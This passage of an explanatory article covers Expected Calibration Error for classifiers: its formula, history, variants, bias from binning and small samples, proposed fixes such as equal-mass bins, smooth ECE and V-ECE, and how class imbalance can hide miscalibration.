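# Expected Calibration Error: Class Imbalance and the Equal Penalty for Over- and Under-Confidence

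## Calibration and how Expected Calibration Error measures it

Expected Calibration Error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's stated probabilities are from how often its answers are right. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means full agreement. Machine learning researchers use it to check whether a system that gives its answers a probability of 90% is right about 90% of the time. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe it as arguably the most popular measure of its kind. Two objections to ECE are that it can look good on data in which one kind of case is rare, and that it penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

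### Classifiers, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph "cat", "dog" or "toad". Most modern classifiers give every class a probability, and the probabilities for one case add up to 1. A photograph might get 0.78 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.10 for toad. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and that probability, 0.78, is the classifier's confidence. With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so practitioners fix one class as the "positive" one (spam, disease, rain) and work with its probability.

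Nothing guarantees that these numbers behave as probabilities should. Developers obtain them by adjusting a model until it does well on examples with known answers, a process called training, and the outputs lie between 0 and 1 because the last step of the calculation squeezes them into that range. Whether 80% of the cases that receive 0.8 really turn out positive is a separate matter, which one can settle only by counting. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a two-class task, write f(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class in case X, and let Y be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is not. Perfect calibration then means

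P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every value s that the classifier gives.

In words: take all the cases that received the value s, and the share of positives among them is s.

The idea of calibration is much older than machine learning. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace it to weather forecasting and reproduce a table that the meteorologist Hallenbeck published in 1920. Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten probability ranges and counted how often rain followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), and after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29% (23%).

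Calibration has to be checked over many forecasts. An 80% forecast of rain leaves a 20% chance of a dry day, so one dry day does not refute it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a single case with a predicted probability of 0.7. The error is 0.3 if the case turns out positive and 0.7 if it does not, so it can never be zero. But ten cases that all receive 0.7 are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven of them are positive.

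Calibration matters to people who act on probabilities. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and going without it on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other rule based only on the forecast can do better. If they are not, the rule can do badly. For example, if it rains on a fifth of the days with a 5% forecast, the person leaves the umbrella at home on many days when it was worth taking.

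A classifier is overconfident when its confidence in the class it favours is higher than the true frequency of that class, and underconfident when it is lower. Over-prediction and under-prediction describe whether the probability given to one fixed class is too high or too low, whether or not the classifier favours that class. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.1 on days when it rains 20% of the time under-predicts rain. The forecaster is also overconfident, because the favoured outcome is a dry day, which gets a confidence of 0.9 but has a true frequency of 0.8.

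### Ranking, base rates and class imbalance

A classifier can be useful even when its probabilities are wrong, if it ranks the right cases highest. A hospital that can examine only the fifty most urgent scans, for example, needs a good order more than exact percentages. Ranking refers to how well the scores place positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the scores' values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect order gives 1.

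Ranking and calibration are different properties, and a change that preserves ranking can ruin calibration. In one example, a model gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case has the higher score in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every score by ten preserves the order and therefore AUROC, but the average score falls from 0.44 to 0.044 while the share of positives remains 40%.

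The base rate of a class is its share of all cases. Class imbalance is a large difference between the base rates of the classes, and the less frequent class is called the rare class. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) uses a data set of heart scans in which only 15 of the 187 test scans are positive, a base rate of 8%. A program that always answered "negative" would be right on 92% of them. The training part of the same data set has 80 scans, half of them positive. Base rates can thus differ sharply between the data used to train a classifier and the data used to test it.

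### The reliability diagram

Hallenbeck's table can be drawn as a graph called a reliability diagram, after an older word for calibration. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis the observed frequency. Because scores can take any value between 0 and 1, few cases share exactly the same score, so analysts group similar scores into bins to have enough cases to calculate a frequency. The bins can be equal-width, covering intervals of the same length such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 however many cases fall in each, or equal-mass, with boundaries chosen so that each bin holds the same number of cases. Each bin contributes one point or bar to the diagram, and for a perfectly calibrated classifier they all lie on the diagonal.

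A point above the diagonal means that the event happened more often than the classifier predicted. Most points for the 1920 forecasts lie slightly above it, so Hallenbeck's forecasts under-predicted rain in most ranges, though the points for the 20–29% and 30–39% bins lie just below. When a two-class classifier is overconfident, its probabilities are too extreme, so the points on the left lie above the diagonal and the points on the right lie below it. Underconfidence reverses this pattern because the probabilities are too close to the middle. If the horizontal axis shows only the confidence in the chosen class and the vertical axis shows accuracy, overconfidence always appears as points below the diagonal.

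Older diagrams plot each bin's point at the middle of the bin, which can show an error where there is none. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with two cases, a negative with a score of 0 and a positive with a score of 1. These scores are perfect, but with two bins and points at 0.25 and 0.75, the diagram shows an error of 0.25 in each bin, half the bin's width. Plotting each point at the average score of the cases in its bin removes the false error, and ECE uses the same average.

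The diagram also gives a bin with five cases the same prominence as a bin with five thousand, so some authors print the counts beside it. Anyone comparing dozens of classifiers needs a single number that weights each bin by how many cases it holds.

### The formula, step by step

ECE is that number. With N cases sorted into bins, and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |.

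Computing ECE requires the confidence of each answer and whether the answer was right. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1, and each answer goes into the bin that contains its confidence. For each non-empty bin, the gap is the mean confidence of its answers minus its accuracy, the share of them that were right. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. ECE is the average of the gaps' absolute values, with each bin weighted by its share of all answers.

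Consider a classifier that gives 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 0.83 | | 1.0 | 0.050 |

With ten equal-width bins, each of the three groups falls into its own bin, and the seven empty bins add nothing. ECE is 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.05. Weighted by the number of answers, the classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of five percentage points.

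Counting correct answers gives the same result. Of the 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95, 570 should be correct, but only 540 are, a shortfall of 30. Of the 300 at 0.75, 225 should be correct and 240 are, a surplus of 15. Of the 100 at 0.55, 55 should be correct and 50 are, a shortfall of 5. These differences add up to 50, which is 0.05 of the 1,000 answers. ECE is always the sum of the absolute differences between the expected and actual number of correct answers in each bin, divided by the total number of answers.

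Average confidence over all 1,000 answers is 0.85 and overall accuracy is 0.83, a difference of only 0.02, because underconfidence in the middle group offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two. ECE prevents this cancellation by dropping the sign of each bin's gap. As a result, it does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, since gaps of +0.05 and −0.05 count the same.

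Real outputs often have several classes and a different confidence for almost every case. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads and five bins. Two pictures have confidences between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.545, and the classifier is right on one of them, so the gap is +0.045. Four have confidences between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of about 0.69, and the classifier is right on three, so the gap is about −0.06. The remaining three have confidences above 0.8, with an average of about 0.87, and the classifier is right on two, so the gap is about +0.20. Weighting the absolute gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. Well over half of it comes from the top bin, which has only three cases, so one confident mistake (a dog classified as a toad with a confidence of 0.92) has a large effect.

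### Where the measure came from

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues first used the measure in a 2014 preprint to compare methods of recalibration, which adjust a trained model's scores to match observed frequencies. They divided the predictions into ten equal-width bins, from [0, 0.1) up to [0.9, 1], and called the weighted average gap the Expected Calibration Error. They also used a stricter measure, the Maximum Calibration Error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Most later authors cite the following year's conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which presents a new recalibration method and again uses ten bins. Both papers deal only with two-class tasks.

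Two years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied ECE to neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* extended ECE to tasks with any number of classes, used it as the main measure of calibration and raised the number of bins to 15. It found that newer networks were not well calibrated, whereas research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks.

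Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network based on a 1998 design, misclassified 44.92% of the test pictures and had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network in a then-current style, misclassified 27.83% but had an ECE of 16.53%. The newer network was much more accurate but much worse calibrated, and its reliability diagram showed overconfidence. They measured ECE values between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text data sets they tried.

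Guo and colleagues linked the change to larger networks and newer training methods, though they did not claim to have established the cause. They pointed to the logarithmic loss, which networks usually learn by minimising. This penalty shrinks as the probability given to the correct class approaches 1, so once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. That extra confidence is often misplaced on new examples. In one training run, the error rate on the test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic loss rose, because the network's probabilities were getting worse.

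"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also presents a remedy that needs little computation, called temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score for each class, and the standard way to convert these scores to probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the sum over all classes. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number T, which the developer chooses to minimize logarithmic loss on examples held back from training. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98, and setting T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ResNet-110's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and LeNet's from 4.85% to 2.02%.

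These results describe older models better than current ones. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's structure matters more for calibration than its size, and that recent models are among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the type of layer ResNet relies on. ECE is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) includes a program that computes it and draws a reliability diagram, along with Guo and colleagues' warning about overconfidence and their temperature scaling. ECE is still usually computed with 10 or 15 equal-width bins, though Lane also mentions 20. The choice is a convention, but it affects the result because binning introduces both noise and systematic error.

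### Top-label ECE and positive-class ECE

The quantities in the formula changed when it was extended from two classes to many. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues compared the mean predicted probability of the positive class in each bin with the actual fraction of positive cases. Guo and colleagues instead compared the mean predicted probability of the class the network chose with the fraction of correct answers. Both versions have the same name and formula, and authors do not always make clear which one they report.

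Top-label ECE compares the classifier's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is correct. The 1,000-answer example and Pavlovic's nine pictures both use this version. It works for any number of classes, and it is the only version anyone can compute for a system that reveals only its best answer and a confidence. It leaves out the probabilities assigned to the other classes. Pavlovic gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera image most probably shows no creature. How the car should behave might depend on whether the remaining probability is assigned to "person" or "animal", but top-label ECE would be the same either way.

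Positive-class ECE applies to two-class tasks. It compares the predicted probability of one fixed class, which can range from 0 to 1, with how often that class occurs. To calculate it from Hallenbeck's table, we can assume that each forecast sits at the middle of its bin, as Silva Filho and colleagues do when they redraw the table. The expected and actual numbers of rainy days then differ by a total of about 6 across the nine occupied bins. Dividing by 123 forecasts gives a positive-class ECE of about 0.05. That is a respectable result for 1920, but a good part of it may be chance because the top two bins contain only one forecast each.

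For a two-class task, positive-class ECE and top-label ECE can differ. Suppose a classifier gives 100 cases a probability of 0.1 for the positive class, and 20 of them turn out positive. It gives another 100 cases a probability of 0.9, and all 100 turn out positive. The classifier under-predicts the positive class by 0.1 in both bins, so positive-class ECE is 0.1. Top-label ECE instead uses the probability of the class the classifier chooses. For the first 100 cases it chooses "negative" with a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 80. For the other 100 it chooses "positive", also with a confidence of 0.9, and is right on all of them. All 200 predictions therefore fall in one bin, where the mean confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 180/200, or 0.9, so top-label ECE is zero.

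Top-label ECE folded the probability scale at 0.5, so cases at 0.1 and 0.9 fell in the same bin, where overconfidence about negatives offset underconfidence about positives. Because folding can cancel gaps in mirrored bins but cannot create new ones, top-label ECE with ten equal-width bins is never larger than positive-class ECE on the same two-class predictions, leaving aside scores that fall exactly on a bin boundary. A low top-label value does not show that the probabilities for a particular class can be trusted.

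When there are more than two classes, an analyst can also compute an ECE for each class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative, and average the results. This measure, which Lane lists as class-wise ECE, uses every probability the classifier gives, whereas top-label ECE uses only the highest. A stricter standard would compare whole lists of probabilities with whole distributions of outcomes, but Lane notes that it would need so many bins that most would be empty.

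### The quantity behind the estimate

The word "expected" in the name refers to an average over all the cases the classifier might meet, not only those in a test set. For the positive-class version, the quantity that the binned formula tries to approximate is

E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

In the formula, E[Y | f(X)] is the true frequency of positives among all cases that receive the same score as X. Subtracting f(X) gives the error of that score. The absolute value bars remove the sign, and the outer E averages over all cases, so common scores count more than rare ones. The top-label version has the same structure, with the confidence in place of f(X) and "the answer is correct" in place of Y.

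Nobody can compute this quantity from a finite test set when scores vary continuously, because most scores occur only once and one outcome is not enough to determine a frequency. Binning gets around this by treating all scores within an interval as equal, so the binned formula gives an estimate. Lane remarks that several authors prefer "empirical" or "estimated" calibration error for this reason. Guo and colleagues show that as the test set grows, the binned value converges to an approximation of the population quantity built from a fixed number of slices. The remaining difference depends on the bins. The formula drops the sign of each bin's error, so opposite errors in different bins do not offset each other, but opposite errors within one bin still can.

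Binning introduces no error in the 1,000-answer example because every answer in a bin has the same confidence. If those 1,000 answers were all the classifier would ever give, the estimate and the population quantity would both be exactly 0.05. If they are a sample from a longer run, 0.05 is only an estimate, since another 600 answers at 0.95 confidence might well include 550 correct answers.

Gopalan and Hu prove that the population ECE is the largest difference in probability that any event defined by confidence and outcome can have between the real outcomes and simulated ones. The simulation replaces each real outcome with a random one, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.95 counts as right with a probability of 0.95, which makes the classifier perfectly calibrated. For the 1,000 answers, the difference is largest for the event "right at 0.95, or wrong at 0.75, or right at 0.55". Its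 probability is 0.570 + 0.075 + 0.055 = 0.70 in the simulation and 0.540 + 0.060 + 0.050 = 0.65 in reality. The difference is 0.05, which equals the ECE. Someone who sees only confidences and outcomes would therefore have a hard time telling a classifier with a very small ECE from a perfectly calibrated one.

### An ECE of zero without telling any cases apart

A program can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about individual cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a base rate of 2%, and a program ignores all symptoms and test results and gives every patient a 0.02 probability of having it. All 10,000 cases fall into one bin, where the mean predicted probability and the share of patients with the disease are both 0.02, so positive-class ECE is 0. Top-label ECE is also 0, because the program always predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.98 and is right 98%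 of the time.

The result does not depend on the bins. If f(X) equals the base rate π for every case, it carries no information about the case, so E[Y | f(X)] is the overall share of positives, π, and the calibration error is |π − π| = 0. Yet the program is useless for finding patients. Sick and healthy people all get the same score, which makes every comparison between them a tie and gives an AUROC of 0.5. The same problem arises with several classes. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0, although it never recognises a dog or a toad.

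Conversely, a classifier can rank cases perfectly and still have a poor ECE. On simulated two-class data, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between the classes. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.99, but its ECE was 0.14. For example, if every positive case had a score of 0.86 and every negative case 0.14, the ranking would be perfect but every score would be off by 0.14. By ECE alone, this nearly perfect classifier is worse than the program that gives everyone the base rate. Its calibration is easy to fix, though, and two of the recalibration methods in the same experiment reduced ECE to 0.00 while leaving AUROC at 1.00. Such methods couldn't make the constant program rank cases, because they adjust each score based only on its value, so identical scores stay identical.

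A program that gives every case the same probability has a positive-class ECE of zero only if that probability equals the share of positive cases in the test data. In the heart-scan data, half of the training cases are positive but only 8% of the test cases are, so a program that learned the base rate in training and gave 0.5 to every test case would have a positive-class ECE of 0.42. A zero shows that the average probability fits the data at hand, but not that the classifier has used any information from the individual cases, so Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE from the beginning.

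## How bins and small samples distort the number

ECE computed on a test set can be higher or lower than the population value. Errors of opposite sign cancel when they fall in the same bin, which lowers ECE. Chance raises it, because the accuracy in a small bin rarely matches the confidence exactly, and the absolute value counts every mismatch as error. Which effect is larger depends on the number of bins and the number of test cases.

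### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of them have a confidence of 0.82, and 360 of these 500 are right (72%). The other half have a confidence of 0.88, and 490 are right (98%). The classifier is overconfident by 0.10 in the first group and underconfident by 0.10 in the second, so its true calibration error is 0.10. But the whole bin has a mean confidence of 0.85 and 850 right answers (85%), so its gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would reveal the full error.

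In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binned ECE never exceeds the true calibration error, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. For any choice of bins, they also construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In these data, the true frequency is far above the score for half of each bin and far below it for the other half.

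They also looked for hidden error in VGG16, an image network, after recalibrating its confidence. On 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins indicated that the real figure was at least twice as high. These numbers are for a root-mean-square version of the measure, but ordinary ECE showed the same pattern. Finer bins also increase chance error, so a figure that rises with the number of bins is not always evidence of hidden error.

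Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that when ECE falls after recalibration, it is hard to tell whether the errors have shrunk or whether overconfidence and underconfidence only cancel more within bins.

### Errors that chance creates

If a bin holds 10 answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all with a confidence of 0.9, nine of them are right on average, but the number varies from one test set to the next.

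| Right answers out of 10 | Probability | Gap | Probability × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | −0.1 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.194 | +0.1 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.057 | +0.2 | 0.011 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.013 | +0.3 or more | 0.004 |

The expected absolute gap is about 0.070 (the rounded entries add up to slightly less), although the true error is zero. If the gaps kept their signs, they would average zero. In a bin of 1,000 such answers, the expected absolute gap is only about 0.008. The expected absolute gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a bin of n answers with a true accuracy of p, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many answers.

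The number of bins affects ECE even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose such a classifier gives 1,000 answers with slightly different confidences, all very close to 0.9. The expected ECE is about 0.008 with one bin and about 0.070 with 100 bins of ten answers each.

### A jump in the quantity itself

More data would reduce the chance error, but even the population ECE can jump when scores barely change. In a task with two equally common inputs, A is always positive and B is always negative. A classifier that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the cases with that score are positive, so its ECE is 0, the best possible value. If A's score rises to 0.501 and B's falls to 0.499, all cases at 0.501 are positive and none at 0.499 are. Each score is then off by 0.499, so the ECE is 0.499, even though the new scores are slightly better than the old ones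 and rank the inputs perfectly.

Whether binning hides this jump depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With ten equal-width bins, 0.499 and 0.501 lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so positive-class ECE is 0.499. With 15 bins, both lie in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, so positive-class ECE is 0.

Such a measure is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the scores can cause a large change in the result. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fully characterises where these jumps occur. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) treats continuity as a basic property that a calibration measure should have. The distance from calibration is a continuous alternative that measures the average amount by which the scores differ from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving both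 scores back to 0.5 makes the classifier perfectly calibrated.

The jumps are related to the difficulty of estimating ECE when scores vary continuously. Kumar and colleagues note that any such estimate must assume the true frequency changes smoothly with the score, and data cannot confirm that assumption. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) likewise attributes the unstable and biased estimates to fundamental limits as well as poor methods.

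### How large the bias is in practice

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. Using the outputs of ten image networks, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They could calculate the true error from these two curves. They drew 1,000 synthetic test sets of each size and compared the average estimate with the true error. They used the root-mean-square version of the measure, which gives large gaps more weight, so their figures don't apply exactly to ordinary ECE.

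Binned estimates were too high in some settings and too low in others, and the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the size of the test set. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because any deviation in a bin can only raise the estimate. This is a problem for recalibration research, which aims to produce such models. Roelofs and colleagues also compared three recalibration methods on each of the ten networks. The method that scored best on the usual 15-bin ECE was also best by their reference estimate for only three networks.

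They focused on bias because an analyst can estimate the variance, the scatter from one test set to another, by resampling the data, but cannot observe the bias. Variance also depended little on the number of bins. Smaller bins have noisier gaps, but much of that noise averages out across bins. Taking the absolute value of each gap shifts the result upward, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

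An ECE above zero is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. In a further simulation, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated model. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. By that standard, the ECE of about 0.05 from Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts is too small to show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

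### Equal-mass bins

The simplest fix is to switch to equal-mass bins. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so with equal-width bins, most answers fall at the top of the scale and the lower bins are sparse. According to Nixon and colleagues, one or two bins typically determine most of the result. A rare class can cause a similar imbalance. Equal-mass bins are narrow where scores are dense and wide where they are sparse, so no bin holds only a handful of cases.

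Nixon and colleagues use them in a measure called Adaptive Calibration Error (ACE). For K classes and R bins per class,

ACE = (1 / KR) Σ_k Σ_r | accuracy(r, k) − confidence(r, k) |.

To compute class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins, the analyst treats each class k in turn as the positive class, sorts the probabilities predicted for it, and splits them into R groups of equal size. When there are many classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and can outweigh the rest. Nixon and colleagues suggest counting only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01.

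Good evidence supports equal-mass bins. Roelofs and colleagues tested three binned estimators and found that all three were less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are less skewed. Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and found that equal-mass measures ranked recalibration methods much more consistently.

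The value can still change even when the ranking is stable. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes ACE as sensitive to the number of bins. The bins can become very wide where predictions are sparse, which leaves more room for over- and under-confidence to cancel out. The boundaries also depend on each classifier's scores, so the bins of two classifiers cover different intervals. Chance still makes the absolute gap in every bin positive.

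### Subtracting the bias

If chance adds a predictable amount to the estimate, an analyst can subtract it. This is easiest for the squared version of calibration error. Writing y_b for the observed frequency in bin b, the debiased estimate is

Σ_b (n_b / N) × [ gap_b² − y_b(1 − y_b) / (n_b − 1) ].

In the bin of 10 answers at 0.9, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.009. The subtracted term also averages 0.009, so the estimate averages zero, as it should. On a single test set, though, the estimate can be negative. If nine of the ten answers are right, the gap is zero and the formula gives −0.01.

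Meteorologists developed this correction, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it reduces the data needed to estimate the squared error. The number of cases needed to get within half the error's true value normally grows in proportion to the number of bins, but the correction reduces this to the square root of the number of bins, as long as no bin is too sparse.

Ordinary ECE has no such formula, because the bias of an absolute value is hard to write down. Kumar and colleagues instead estimate the bias by simulation. They redraw the frequency in each bin many times from a normal distribution around the observed one, compute how much the average simulated ECE exceeds the observed ECE, and subtract the difference from the observed ECE. In tests on ImageNet with 15 and 100 bins, this brought estimates from small samples much closer to the binned value for the full set of 47,000 photographs. They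 call the method a heuristic and give no guarantee that it works. It can fail in small bins. If all ten answers in a bin are right, for example, the simulated spread is zero and nothing is subtracted for that bin. Debiasing also doesn't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

### Choosing the number of bins by a rule

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When accuracy first falls, the sweep goes back to the previous number of bins and computes the error. They reason that a well-trained classifier should be right more often when it is more confident, so a fall in accuracy probably means the bins have become too small.

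In the simulations based on real networks, the sweep had about 30% less absolute bias than the debiased estimator. It also led to the same choice of recalibration method as the reference estimate for seven of the ten networks, compared with three for the usual ECE. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, so an analyst choosing between the two has to estimate how miscalibrated the model is before measuring it. The sweep also assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, and it can mislead when that is false.

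### Smoothing instead of binning

Bins have sharp edges, and kernel estimators avoid them by letting each case contribute to a neighbourhood of its score, with less weight further away. The best known is smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*. It takes each outcome minus its score, y_i − f_i, spreads this difference along the probability scale with a bell-shaped curve K of width σ, and adds up the absolute value of the smoothed result:

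smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/N) Σ_i K_σ(t − f_i)(y_i − f_i) | dt.

The width σ, or bandwidth, has the same role as the bin width. The method automatically chooses the σ that equals the error it produces, which a computer can find quickly by search. Lane notes that the method also reflects the curve at 0 and 1 to reduce distortion at the ends of the scale, and warns that another kernel measure has the same name.

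Smoothing removes the jump. With A at 0.501 and B at 0.499, the two differences are large but opposite, and their scores are almost the same, so they nearly cancel. Smooth ECE is about 0.02, while ordinary ECE is 0.499. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their measure is consistent with the distance from calibration. However, because it combines errors at neighbouring scores by design, it no longer estimates exactly the quantity that ECE is meant to estimate.

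The automatic bandwidth also makes results harder to compare with older ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, therefore fixes σ at 0.05, which makes the measure behave much like ECE with bins of that width. Fixing σ weakens the guarantee, so the result can be anywhere from 0.05 below the distance from calibration to 21 times that distance.

Other kernel estimators estimate the true frequency at each score and then average the absolute calibration errors. They can handle whole lists of class probabilities, for which bins are impractical, but their accuracy depends heavily on the bandwidth. Roelofs and colleagues tested one that had the least bias of the estimators they compared when models were perfectly calibrated, but by far the most when models were realistic.

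### Scoring a recalibrator on held-out data

No method can remove the bias completely. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a classifier that gives every case a probability of 0.5. If the true share of positives is θ, the classifier's calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The expected value of any estimate from n cases is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, so no estimate can be right on average for every θ.

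Their estimator, V-ECE, is biased downwards, so on average it underestimates the calibration error. It splits the test set into five parts, trains a recalibrator on four and scores the cases in the fifth, repeating this until it has scored every part once. For two classes, the recalibrator only has to indicate whether each score is too low or too high. If it raises the score f, the case contributes y − f, where y is the true label. If it lowers the score, the case contributes f − y. The estimate is the average of these contributions.

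For example, take the group of 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 540 (90%) were right. If the recalibrator lowers the confidence, whether to 0.90 or to 0.70, the average contribution is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, the correct error, because only the direction of the change matters. If it raises the confidence, the average contribution is −0.05. Mistakes by the recalibrator can therefore only reduce the expected value. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected value is zero whether the recalibrator raises or lowers the confidence. V-ECE sets negative totals to zero, which brings back a small upward bias when the true error is close to zero.

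The default recalibrator applies temperature scaling, then corrects the remaining miscalibration with a series of small decision trees. On a laptop, it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases for two classes and 2.6 seconds for more than two, which is slow compared with a binned average but still practical.

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic classifiers with known errors. They took the predictions of eight models on each of 22 two-class and 21 multiclass data sets, giving 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they trained a separate model, TabICLv2, on one part of the data to predict the real outcomes from the classifier's scores. They then treated its output on the test part as the true probabilities and drew new outcomes from them three times. The true error is the average difference between the classifier's scores and these probabilities,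 so it is known exactly.

Most of the methods that fit and score on the same cases overestimated the binary absolute error, the quantity that positive-class ECE estimates, in 69% to 98% of the draws. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. In the multiclass tests, V-ECE overestimated the error in 5% to 10% of the draws, and the one existing kernel estimator did so in 99%. V-ECE typically underestimated the error, with a median estimate of 84% of the true binary error and about 72% of the multiclass one.

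Default V-ECE was the most accurate method for the multiclass errors. For the binary absolute error, it did not differ significantly from plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and a version with a simpler recalibrator was slightly better than both. Methods that fit and score on the same cases were also better at ranking the binary models by calibration. For two-class tasks, using equal-mass bins therefore works about as well as the more elaborate V-ECE. These results come from the inventors of V-ECE and depend on how closely TabICLv2 reproduces real miscalibration. They also mostly concern small errors, since the median true error of the binary classifiers was only 0.012.

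All these repairs estimate the average absolute gap or, in the squared and smooth versions, a closely related quantity. The program that gives every patient the 2% base rate has a true error of zero, so a more accurate estimator only brings its measured error closer to zero. Gaps of +0.05 and −0.05 still add the same amount to the total, though Berta and colleagues also show how to split that total into overconfidence and underconfidence.

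## What ECE hides when a class is rare

The true ECE can be small even when a model's probabilities for a rare class are badly wrong, so estimating it more accurately may not reveal the problem. Class imbalance causes this in three ways. Errors in small probabilities are small in absolute terms, and errors on a few cases carry little weight in the average. In top-label ECE, the many predictions of a common class can also offset the errors in the few predictions of a rare one.

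### Small probabilities make small gaps

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a model gives every patient a 0.001 probability of having it. The disease is ten times as common as the model predicts. All the patients fall in the lowest bin, where the mean probability is 0.001 and the observed frequency is 0.01, so positive-class ECE is only 0.009. Top-label ECE is the same, because the model predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.999 and is right 99% of the time.

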